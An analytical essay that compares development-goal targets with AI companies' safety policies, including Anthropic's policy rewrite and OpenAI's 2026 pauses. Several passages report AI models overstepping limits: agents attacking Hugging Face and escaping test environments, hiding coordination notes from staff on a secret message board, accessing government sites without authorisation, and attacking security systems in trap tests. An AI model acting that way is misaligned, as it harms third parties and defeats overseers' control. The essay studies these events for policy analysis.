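An insider can establish facts that outside statistics would not reveal, such as who asked for a piece of work and what reason they gave. Karnofsky advised on many of the questions that arose from the ASL-3 standard, so his account is good evidence that the policy came up in decisions and gave some staff a reason to act. His claim about what Anthropic would have done without the policy is still a judgement. He also has an interest in the answer, because he helped devise the policy, works for the company and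 is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His criticisms do not remove this problem, because he was making the case for the new policy, and both the success and the failures he describes fit his argument that companies respond best to ambitious but achievable goals.

The dates give him some support, since Anthropic published its plan for the safeguards seven months before it needed them. But OpenAI applied similar filters to GPT-5 only three months after Anthropic switched its own on. OpenAI had a biology threshold too, so the similarity may come from the two policies or from a worry about biological weapons that both companies shared. The companies whose frameworks set no thresholds are a poor comparison, because they differ from Anthropic in many other ways, including how capable their models are. Internal plans from before September 2023 would be a better test, because they would show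 which safeguards the staff already intended to build.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguards prevented any harm. According to Karnofsky, nine months after they went live, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they were meant to reduce was high, and it could not show that the risk was low either. Researchers can measure child mortality but struggle to trace changes in it to the goals. The safeguards are easier to trace to the policy, but their effect on harm is almost impossible to observe.

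### Astra and the Critical threshold

Anthropic's policy led people to add something to a product. OpenAI's decisions about Astra in the summer of 2026 are a harder test, because the company also had to stop work it wanted to do. Those decisions are difficult to interpret because a serious incident came just before the threshold finding.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days later, and that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days. Straight after the incident, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution in a restricted form fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

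In the first week of August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. At the end of that week, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI found after several days of tests that Astra might be Critical. It announced the finding the next day.

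OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release. The largest run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, its first, on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

The threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as though it was over. If it was, it had begun by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In its September account, OpenAI also placed the pause after the Hugging Face incident. Researchers may have seen signs of Astra's abilities before the formal conclusion, so the two causes can't be fully separated, but the incident alone would explain the timing.

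OpenAI gave several explanations for the slowdown. Its August post cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra. The company also told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the hack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason, saying that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company looks better if it is following a plan than if it is responding to an accident, so statements that play down the incident deserve less weight than the dates.

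Several other measures did result from the threshold. After its conclusion about Astra, OpenAI extended its new monitoring to every use of the model with tools, though its general rule covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. It put Astra under its strictest security, and on 18 August was still holding back many workloads until engineers had moved them to safer environments. Because of the finding, OpenAI also offered Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and warned ordinary users that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The public also learned of a dangerous ability in a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

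OpenAI had not announced a release date, so how much delay the threshold added is unknown. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Altman said the training pause would affect later models and that the next model was still coming soon (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

The Critical designation did not itself halt any development, although the framework promised a halt at that level. By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. It had imposed the restrictions earlier, when Critical was only a possibility. That was more cautious than waiting for certainty, and OpenAI says it came at great cost. The Astra case therefore doesn't show whether the company would stop if a model had definitely reached the threshold and there was no prospect of adequate safeguards.

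Anthropic is a rough comparison, because its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. But Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally in February, and on 14 August it said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Only OpenAI, which still had a promise to pause, did so, as one would expect if such promises matter. However, this compares only two companies, and their incidents differed in that OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment and Anthropic's had not.

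OpenAI also faced internal pressure to pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. 刘 relays a theory from some online commenters that a company could cite safety to cover for a training run that had gone badly, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. No published evidence suggests that OpenAI did this, but the theory is hard to dismiss because the company did not publish the test results that would show what it was waiting for.

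### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped work at other times in 2026 without reference to a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

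A broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

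During that pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or held back | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Internal access to a model for long tasks | Failures during use |
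| July and August | Research runs with code or internet tools, then two weeks of reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face, perhaps with early evidence about Astra |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Possible Critical capability |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents exceeding their instructions |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour |

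Only the restrictions of 7 August clearly depended on a capability threshold. In most of the other cases, OpenAI was responding to its models' behavior rather than their capabilities. Astra was the first model it designated as Critical, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had no such designation. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every research run in which a model used tools. Forlini reports that the agents had worked together for months before the hack and had left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so the weakness lay in its research environment.

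The incident also changed how OpenAI tested Astra. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the attack had occurred and added traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, did so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The threshold might eventually have led OpenAI to write such a test, but the company says the incident prompted this one.

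By 11 September, Altman had raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects the idea to resignations, warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework that contained the threshold.

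In September, OpenAI paused training in response to incidents alone, which makes it more likely that it would have paused in August even without a threshold. The threshold may still have helped in September. By then OpenAI had monitoring and rules for interrupting a run, some of which it had put in place for Astra, and these make it easier for a company to stop.

A threshold can also give a warning sooner. OpenAI used its biology threshold this way in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level. The pauses in July and September came after models had misbehaved, in one case harming another company. The Astra tests prompted restrictions four weeks before the model's release, and OpenAI has reported no attack by Astra on anyone's systems before then.

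## How ambitious should a commitment be?

A commitment changes nothing if it only promises what would happen anyway, but if it is impossible to meet, nobody has a practical reason to start. Those setting the level can estimate what is feasible from past performance, or work out what it would take to remove the harm. The MDG targets were mostly projections of past trends, while the governments that negotiated the SDGs often chose targets that would end a problem altogether. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Its safety policy began with what would make the risk low, but since February 2026 its own plans have depended on what the company thinks it can achieve.

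### Where the MDG levels came from

Jan Vandemoortele co-chaired the UN group that assembled the MDGs in 2001. By his account, the targets were projections to 2015 of the world's progress in the 1970s and 1980s. *On setting global targets* (Vandemoortele, 2010) charts two examples. Global under-five mortality fell from 223 per 1,000 in 1960 to 132 in 1980 and 103 in 1990, and the projection reaches 34 in 2015, a cut of two thirds from 1990. (Later estimates lowered the 1990 figure to about 90.) Primary school enrolment rose from 48 per cent in 1960 to 79 per cent in 1990, and the projection reaches 100 per cent in 2015.

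The enrolment target fits the trend well, since another 25 years at roughly one percentage point a year would take 79 per cent to 100. For child mortality, the fit depends on how one draws the line. The rate fell by 29 points in the 1980s. At the same number of points a year, it would have reached about 30 in 2015, slightly better than the target. As a percentage, though, the decline in the 1980s was about 2.5 per cent a year, and at that pace the rate would have reached only

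$$ 103 \times 0.975^{25} \approx 55. $$

Getting to 34 required a fall of 4.3 per cent a year. This percentage is a better guide than a straight line, which would soon fall below zero deaths. By that measure, meeting the projection required progress more than two thirds faster than before.

Vandemoortele mainly objects to how people used the targets. The world can meet a collective target while many countries miss it. Extreme poverty had halved worldwide by 2010, largely because of China, but had not halved in sub-Saharan Africa even by 2015. In the Elcano Royal Institute's *Changing the Course of MDGs by Changing the Discourse*, he argued that people should adapt the global targets to a country's circumstances before applying them to it. *The MDG Conundrum* (Vandemoortele, 2009) adds that proportional targets are extremely hard for countries with low human development to meet, and that people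 had used the goals mostly to call for more aid or to promote their own policy frameworks.

The UN and the development banks applied the targets country by country anyway. The World Bank's 2009 monitoring report classed countries as having achieved a goal, or as on track, off track or seriously off track (Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein, 2010, *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured*). The Asian Development Bank used a similar scheme, in which a country that was improving but would meet a target late counted as "off track-slow". Hamid Tabatabai, who worked on an international programme against child labour, replied to Vandemoortele in the International Poverty Centre's *MDG Targets* (2007). He agreed that the goals were probably meant to speed up existing trends, but observed that the UN's own documents repeatedly contradicted Vandemoortele's interpretation.

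Applying the targets to individual countries was attractive because voters and donors can't hold any particular government responsible when the world misses a collective target. A collective target therefore also needs each country to take on a share that suits its starting point. The World Summit for Children had asked for this in 1990, saying that countries would first need to adapt its goals to their own realities. An article from UNU-WIDER, a UN research institute, recommended the same for the MDGs. It argued that countries with widespread HIV could not possibly meet several of the targets by 2015, and that classing them all as failures would be unfair to those working hard against the epidemic.

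### The fairness objection

William Easterly went further in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (2009), arguing that the UN's definition of success made African countries more likely to fail, even when they were progressing at least as fast as other regions had. The targets varied in whether they set a fixed level or a proportional change, and in whether they counted people who had something or people who lacked it. He found no consistent reason for these choices.

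Universal primary schooling is a fixed level, so a country with 40 per cent of its children in school has to add 60 percentage points to reach it, while one with 95 per cent has to add five. The drinking water target, which was to halve the share of people *without* safe water, shows how much wording can matter. If a country raises the share with safe water from 40 to 65 per cent, the share without it falls from 60 to 35 per cent. That is a drop of less than half, so the country misses the target. A second country that goes from 90 to 95 per cent meets it, because the share without safe water falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Had the UN asked countries to increase the share *with* safe water by half, the first country would have succeeded and the second could not have, because it would have needed to reach 135 per cent.

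Michael Clemens, Charles Kenny and Todd Moss made a related objection in *The Trouble with the MDGs* (2007). They compared the progress the goals required with countries' past progress, and found that many poor countries would need to improve at rates with little or no historical precedent. More aid could not be relied on to close the gap. They worried that when countries missed the goals, donors and voters might conclude that aid and reform had failed in places where both were working. They wanted later goals to be specific to each country and to take its history into account.

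Neither objection shows that the targets were too ambitious for the world, since a target can be reasonable for the global average and still be a bad standard for judging Niger. But if a government loses support for policies that are working because it is labelled a failure, an overambitious target can do harm that a modest one would not.

### Attainment or pace

Take a country where 180 of every 1,000 children died before age five in 1990, and suppose that it then cut the rate by 3 per cent a year for 25 years:

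$$ 180 \times 0.97^{25} \approx 84. $$

The country cut its child mortality rate by more than half, from 180 to 84 deaths per thousand, but it missed the target because a two-thirds cut would have brought the rate to 60. If the rate kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would reach 60 in 2026, eleven years late. A country that went from 30 to 10 met the target, although it saved only 20 children per thousand, compared with 96 in the country that missed it.

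Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein would ask whether the country's progress sped up. They see the MDGs as political commitments that set priorities, and they think the fair test is whether a government did more to honour them than before. Whatever the level in 2015, cutting child deaths by 3 per cent a year is a large improvement if the country had been managing 1 per cent before the goals, but a disappointment if it had already been managing 4 per cent.

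A target can be met without progress accelerating, or missed even though it did. The world met its drinking water target in 2010, five years early, largely because it was already on course to do so. The UN advertised this as a success, but Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein found that only a third of countries had improved access faster than before. The world missed the child mortality target, although McArthur and Rasmussen later found that progress had accelerated in the poorest countries. (Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein had found no acceleration for most indicators in most countries, but they had only a few years of data after 2000.) Two cases are limited evidence, but they show why the ease of reaching a target is a poor measure of its value.

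Judging countries by their change of pace is unfair in some ways too. A government that was already doing well gets no credit for carrying on, while one that neglected its clinics in the 1990s can easily improve on its record. A country close to full school enrolment cannot speed up at all. Researchers also need reliable figures from before and after the commitment to measure a change of pace, and many poor countries don't have them. And people may care about the level itself, since a mother in the country with 84 deaths per 1,000 faces the same danger whether the rate is falling quickly or slowly.

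### Targets of zero

The SDGs largely replaced the MDGs' halving targets with targets of zero or universal coverage. Target 1.1 is to eradicate extreme poverty everywhere by 2030, target 2.1 is to end hunger, and target 6.1 is to achieve safe and affordable drinking water for all. Such targets avoid some of the problems with halving. The world can have no extreme poverty only if every country has none, so the collective and national targets are the same. It also makes no difference whether a target measures the share of people with water or the share without it, because one is 100 per cent exactly when the other is zero. Governments also don't have to justify a target that would leave half of the hungry still hungry.

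The distance problem gets worse, however. To reach target 3.2's rate of 25 per 1,000 by 2030, the country that was at 84 in 2015 would need to cut its rate by nearly 8 per cent a year, up from 3 per cent a year before then. The country that reached 10 had already met the new target before the target period began. Governments chose 25 to represent an end to preventable child deaths. In goals like this, ending something often means reducing it to a level people regard as tolerable. The World Bank similarly defined its goal of ending extreme poverty as a world rate of 3 per cent.

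The resolution that adopted the SDGs lets each government set its own national targets, guided by the global ambition but adjusted for national circumstances. A country can therefore base its ideal on the harm to be prevented and its plan on its own capacity. But nothing forces it to raise the plan to match the ideal. Anthropic's policy now has the same structure and weakness.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

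Anthropic's original policy set the safeguards for each level of dangerous capability according to what would keep the risk acceptable, and the company promised not to train or release a model without them. It defined the ASL-3 safeguards in detail and put them in place in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost, but left those for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic says it knew that one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards, and hoped that by the time it needed them, governments would see the danger and help.

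By February 2026 Anthropic no longer expected this help to arrive in time. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but its tests could rarely show that a model had definitely crossed one, so the public case for action was weak. The higher safeguards also looked unachievable. As an example, the company cites the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of AI models from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible".

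According to Karnofsky, Anthropic staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft once models reached the next thresholds for weapons and AI research, and the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think either would be a good idea for Anthropic.

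The new policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Instead, it separates Anthropic's own plan from its recommendations for the industry. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the gap between the two widens as models become more dangerous.

At the lowest threshold, which concerns novices and known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee it. A model reaches the next threshold when it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon. At that threshold, the recommendation also covers well-funded attackers and probably requires security near RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans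 to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

The gap is widest for models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. Under the recommendation, a developer should be able to argue that neither teams backed by leading states nor company insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing risk at that point, but writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

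### The case for achievable goals

Karnofsky thinks goals work best on a company when they are ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak defences, his main example of success, were hard to build but proved possible. The ASL-3 security standard worked less well because people interpreted it either as something achievable that demanded little or as something too demanding to be realistic. The standards for the next level were far from achievable. Staff trying to plan for them could not just work out how to get the best security available in two years, because the policy required something else. The standards also gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold.

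Karnofsky measures success by how much risk a policy removes for each unit of cost to the business. He says he places no value on the business goals in themselves, but he worries that a safety policy requiring great sacrifices for small gains will lose support inside the company and credibility outside it. Clemens, Kenny and Moss had a similar fear about aid, although Karnofsky doesn't mention development goals. He also expects achievable goals to do more for regulation, because lawmakers are more willing to require a practice that companies already follow than one nobody has tried.

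For its roadmap, Anthropic therefore asked who would have to do each piece of work, whether those people thought they could do it, and in what circumstances the company might regret promising it. The last question matters to Karnofsky because an achievable goal can still direct effort to the wrong place, as he thinks the old policy may have done in information security.

The water target suggests a test that Anthropic's questions leave out, which is whether the work would have happened without the goal. People who have to carry out a goal have good reason to choose one they're confident of reaching and to describe it as ambitious. Outsiders could judge better if the company published, next to each goal, what it would expect to do by the same date without the goal. This would serve as a baseline, as the earlier trend did for researchers judging the MDGs.

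Karnofsky gives separate reasons for dropping the promise to pause. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and hire. He expected a company that paused alone in the political climate of early 2026 to look deluded rather than prudent. He also thinks a company is more credible in proposing that everyone slow down if it is doing well in the race. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause by one company would be right, but they depend on politics and on how convincing the evidence is, and he doubts anyone could write them into a policy in advance.

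### What an achievable goal leaves in place

Critics of the rewrite reply that danger does not depend on what a company finds achievable. If a model could help a hostile state and its developer can stop only criminals, the state could still steal the model, however good the plan for stopping criminals. Anthropic accepts this, and has promised to state in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. This will let readers see the gap between the risk and the safeguards, but it will not close it. Several critics also doubt that others will follow recommendations that Anthropic itself does not promise to follow.

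How bad it is to set achievable goals depends on how risk responds to partial safeguards. Karnofsky thinks incremental improvements reduce risk incrementally, which makes it sensible to start with measures that are achievable and take few resources. He doesn't believe disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become dramatically better than anyone is planning. If risk instead stays high until safeguards approach some demanding level and then drops steeply, pursuing achievable goals could take years of effort and leave the world about as exposed as before.

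Both patterns probably occur. When a company makes its model harder to jailbreak, some attackers give up and others make mistakes, so even imperfect defences help. Theft of a model's weights is different because a state can keep trying, and once it succeeds, it has a permanent copy. The case for achievable goals is therefore stronger for misuse by amateurs than for theft by states, but Anthropic relaxed its promise mainly because of the safeguards against states.

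Judging by pace also doesn't excuse the company, though it might excuse the country with 84 child deaths per 1,000. When child mortality falls by 3 per cent a year, the danger to children is shrinking. But if an AI company's models become more dangerous faster than its safeguards improve, the risk grows, and a record of steady improvement would hide that. The company would have to show that its safeguards are gaining on the capabilities they are meant to contain.

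Other critics object that Anthropic's calls for regulation are too quiet. They argue that if competition is forcing the company to give up protections it believes the world needs, it should say so as loudly as it can, because what leading developers say affects what politicians consider possible. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies, and answers that the new policy is designed to support outside auditing and legislation. Critics also question his view that regulation has not come close to requiring a pause. They point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies are supposed to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. But the companies make that determination themselves, so the code leaves them much of the discretion that Anthropic's policy does.

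### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

For many critics, the main issue was trust. They saw Anthropic's promise to stop if safeguards fell short as the point of the policy, and people had supported the company or gone to work there because of it. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees compared the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. This critic argues that the policy was never binding if the company's leaders could abandon it whenever they changed their minds, and that Anthropic should have described it as a statement of current intentions.

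Karnofsky says he never expected the changes to be limited to details. In his experience, new kinds of projects often end up almost unrecognisable, and he was not hoping for a voluntary pause when he helped devise the idea for such policies in 2023. METR's first post on them suggested that companies include an escape clause in case less careful competitors were moving ahead. He accepts there is probably some truth in the complaint, but had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. He also wishes the original policy had given less of an impression that Anthropic was committing itself alone.

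The text mostly supports the critics. Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as a commitment to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A footnote in the 2024 version did allow the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones, but only if Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic could have kept the promise until that exception applied. Karnofsky considers this a defensible alternative, but he thinks it would have left teams preparing for standards that they did not expect to meet. Anthropic did change the policy openly and before it had a model that required the higher safeguards, which is better than abandoning the promise during a crisis. Still, the promise lasted only until keeping it seemed likely to require large sacrifices.

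Karnofsky had also doubted that any leading company would slow down much on its own because of a policy like this. Companies have since slowed down for other reasons. After OpenAI's pauses in August and September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a successor.

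In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to go slowly enough to steer. He describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and says they demonstrate principles he wants written into law. No published threshold required them, and in early December the July version of the policy was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page. The slowdown is evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without having bound itself to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have demanded it, and the company is free to end it. The waiting period also repeats the split in the policy, because Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

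### Clauses about competitors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI make some of their safeguards depend on what other companies do, but they start from opposite defaults. OpenAI sets a fixed standard and allows an exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists much the same conditions more briefly.

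Anthropic begins with its own plan and promises to do more in certain situations. It promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are careful, but only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Under a weaker clause, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

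| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Meet the framework's standard | Carry out the company's own plan |
| What a careless competitor changes | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | No promise to delay applies, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| What careful competitors change | Nothing | Anthropic must match them, with delay if needed |
| If the evidence about competitors is unclear | The standard stays in force | Anthropic uses its own judgement |

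The last row probably matters most, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models and internal security. Without evidence about competitors, OpenAI remains bound by its stricter rule, while Anthropic is usually not bound by any promise to delay. Karnofsky concedes that such evidence is very hard to get, and regards these clauses mainly as signals of intent, with small benefits and small downsides.

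OpenAI's clause has a different weakness in its test of overall risk. Suppose one careless company's model creates a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and every further company that lowers its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each of these further companies could plausibly say that its own contribution was not meaningful, but ten of them would double the chance to 10 per cent. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless company offers limited help, because it ties everyone's minimum to the worst performer.

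Anthropic faces the same problem when it argues that its models add little to a danger that competitors have already created. It allows itself to use this argument, but its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use, but they set no limit on the total risk.

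Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could work well if several companies made it and each could see what the others were doing. Without that knowledge, every company might be willing to delay but not be obliged to, because each would still be waiting for strong evidence about the others. Anthropic writes that the best remedy is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI published its own call for shared safety standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day that Amodei set out his proposals for legislation.

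## Do the indicators measure what matters?

A target can be set at a sensible level and still fail to serve its purpose, because the indicator is usually a proxy for the outcome people want. The MDG indicator for water tracked types of wells and pipes, regardless of whether the water was clean. The main schooling indicators counted children in school, even if they could not read. The indicator for maternal deaths does measure the outcome itself, but many countries lack complete records of those deaths.

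### Improved water and safe water

One MDG target was to halve the share of people without safe drinking water. Its indicator was the share of people using an "improved" source, such as piped water, a borehole, or a protected well or spring. WHO and UNICEF, which jointly monitor drinking water, relied on experts to judge which types of source were likely to be safe, and the indicator did not involve testing the water.

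Bain, Gundry and colleagues (2012), in *Accounting for water quality in monitoring access to safe drinking-water*, used water tests to correct the official figures on access to safe water. In 2004 and 2005, surveyors in Ethiopia, Jordan, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Tajikistan had sampled roughly 1,500 sources per country and tested them for faecal bacteria, arsenic, fluoride and nitrates. If 80 per cent of a country's boreholes met WHO guidelines, Bain and colleagues counted only 80 per cent of the people using boreholes as having safe water. The correction lowered the share of people with safe water in 2008 by 16 percentage points in Nicaragua, 15 in Nigeria, 11 in Ethiopia and 7 in Tajikistan. The share barely changed in Jordan, where the piped supply was almost free of contamination. In Nigeria, the correction raised the number of people without safe water by 22 million.

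Counting contaminated sources as safe also exaggerates progress. Suppose the share of people with an improved source rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The share without one halves, so the country meets the target. But if one in five improved sources is contaminated throughout the period, the share with safe water rises only from 40 to 60 per cent. The share without it falls by a third, from 60 to 40 per cent, so the country misses the target.

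Bain and colleagues had to assume that each type of source was as clean in 1990 as in 2004, because nobody had comparable data for 1990. That lack of data is also why they think the choice of indicator was perhaps inevitable. The UN needed a single percentage that it could calculate back to the baseline year. The choice had a practical cost, however, because a government could improve its figure by installing new sources but not by keeping old ones clean. (Bain and Gundry had an interest in water testing, as inventors named on a patent application for a testing device.)

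*Global Access to Safe Water* (Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram, 2012) extended the correction to the rest of the world by predicting contamination from national statistics. It estimated that 28 per cent of people used unsafe water in 2010, the year the world met its target, compared with 11 per cent by the official indicator.

For the SDGs, WHO and UNICEF adopted a stricter indicator, the share of people using "safely managed" water, which must be on the premises, available when needed and free from contamination. In 2015, 91 per cent of people used an improved source (UN-Water, *WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Program (JMP) launch 2015 Progress Update and MDG Assessment*, 2015), but only 71 per cent used safely managed water (WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme, *Progress on Drinking Water, Sanitation and Hygiene*, 2017). The 2017 report had national estimates of safely managed water for only 96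 countries, with 35 per cent of the world's population.

The new indicator is closer to what people want from a water supply, but estimates of it are much less certain. UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025) reports that 2.1 billion people lack safely managed water. Eawag's *Four billion people estimated to lack safe drinking water services* (2024) summarises a study by Esther Greenwood and colleagues, who estimated the number at more than 4 billion in 2020. They trained a model on satellite data and household surveys from 27 countries, then used it to predict conditions in 135 countries, about half of which had no national estimate.

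One likely reason for the difference is how the two groups combine the requirements. WHO and UNICEF often have a separate figure for each requirement and use the lowest. If 70 per cent of people have water at home and 70 per cent have clean water, this method gives 70 per cent, although as few as 40 per cent might have both.

Even a clean source doesn't guarantee clean drinking water, because water picks up bacteria while people carry and store it. *Accounting for drinking water quality in measuring multidimensional poverty in Ethiopia* describes a 2016 survey in which 68 per cent of households used improved sources. Testers found water free of *E. coli*, which indicates faecal contamination, at the source for 15 per cent of households and at the point of use for only 6 per cent.

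### Schooling and learning

The indicators for the MDG on primary education included enrolment, completion and literacy. Literacy was measured only among people aged 15 to 24, so it showed little about what current pupils were learning.

The World Bank and UNESCO's statistics institute later combined schooling and reading in one indicator. The World Bank's *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) defines learning poverty as being unable to read and understand a simple text by age 10. If $S$ is the share of primary-aged children out of school and $L$ is the share of pupils who read below the minimum level, then learning poverty is

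$$ S + (1 - S)L. $$

The learning poverty formula counts all children out of school as unable to read well enough. The first estimate for low- and middle-income countries was 53 per cent. A country would have that rate if 10 per cent of its children were out of school and 48 per cent of its pupils read below the minimum level. If it then enrolled every child and the new pupils learned as well as existing ones, learning poverty would fall only to 48 per cent. If none of the new pupils learned to read, the rate would stay at 53 per cent even though the country had reached its enrolment target.

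Newer estimates are worse. *Report finds 70% of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'* (2022) puts the share at 57 per cent before the pandemic and an estimated 70 per cent after it.

The SDG indicators include reading and mathematics, but these data arrive slowly. The latest world figure for reading in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) is from 2019, when 58 per cent of students reached the minimum level by the end of primary school. The report's primary completion rate, 88 per cent, is for 2024. Completion has risen partly because far fewer pupils repeat a year. This could mean that children are learning more or that schools are promoting pupils who have fallen behind, and the completion rate does not show which.

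### Estimating maternal deaths

The maternal mortality ratio is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. A death counts as maternal if it occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy or its treatment. The SDG target is a global ratio below 70 by 2030.

Surveys measure maternal mortality less well than child mortality because maternal deaths are much rarer. If the true ratio is 200 deaths per 100,000 live births, a survey covering 10,000 births would include about 20 deaths. Chance alone could make that 11 or 29, which would give an estimated ratio of 110 or 290. Because the women who died can't be interviewed, surveys often ask respondents about their sisters. This captures more deaths, but many of them happened years earlier, and the respondent may not know that her sister was pregnant.

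The UN's estimation group for maternal mortality fills the gaps with a statistical model that predicts deaths partly from income per person, the fertility rate and the share of births attended by a skilled health worker. Estimates from such models can differ widely on progress even when they are close for the most recent year. In 2010 the UN group estimated that the world ratio had fallen 35 per cent, from 400 deaths per 100,000 births in 1990 to 260 in 2008. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated a fall of 22 per cent, from 320 to 251. The two estimates differed by only 9 deaths per 100,000 births for 2008, but by 80 for 1990.

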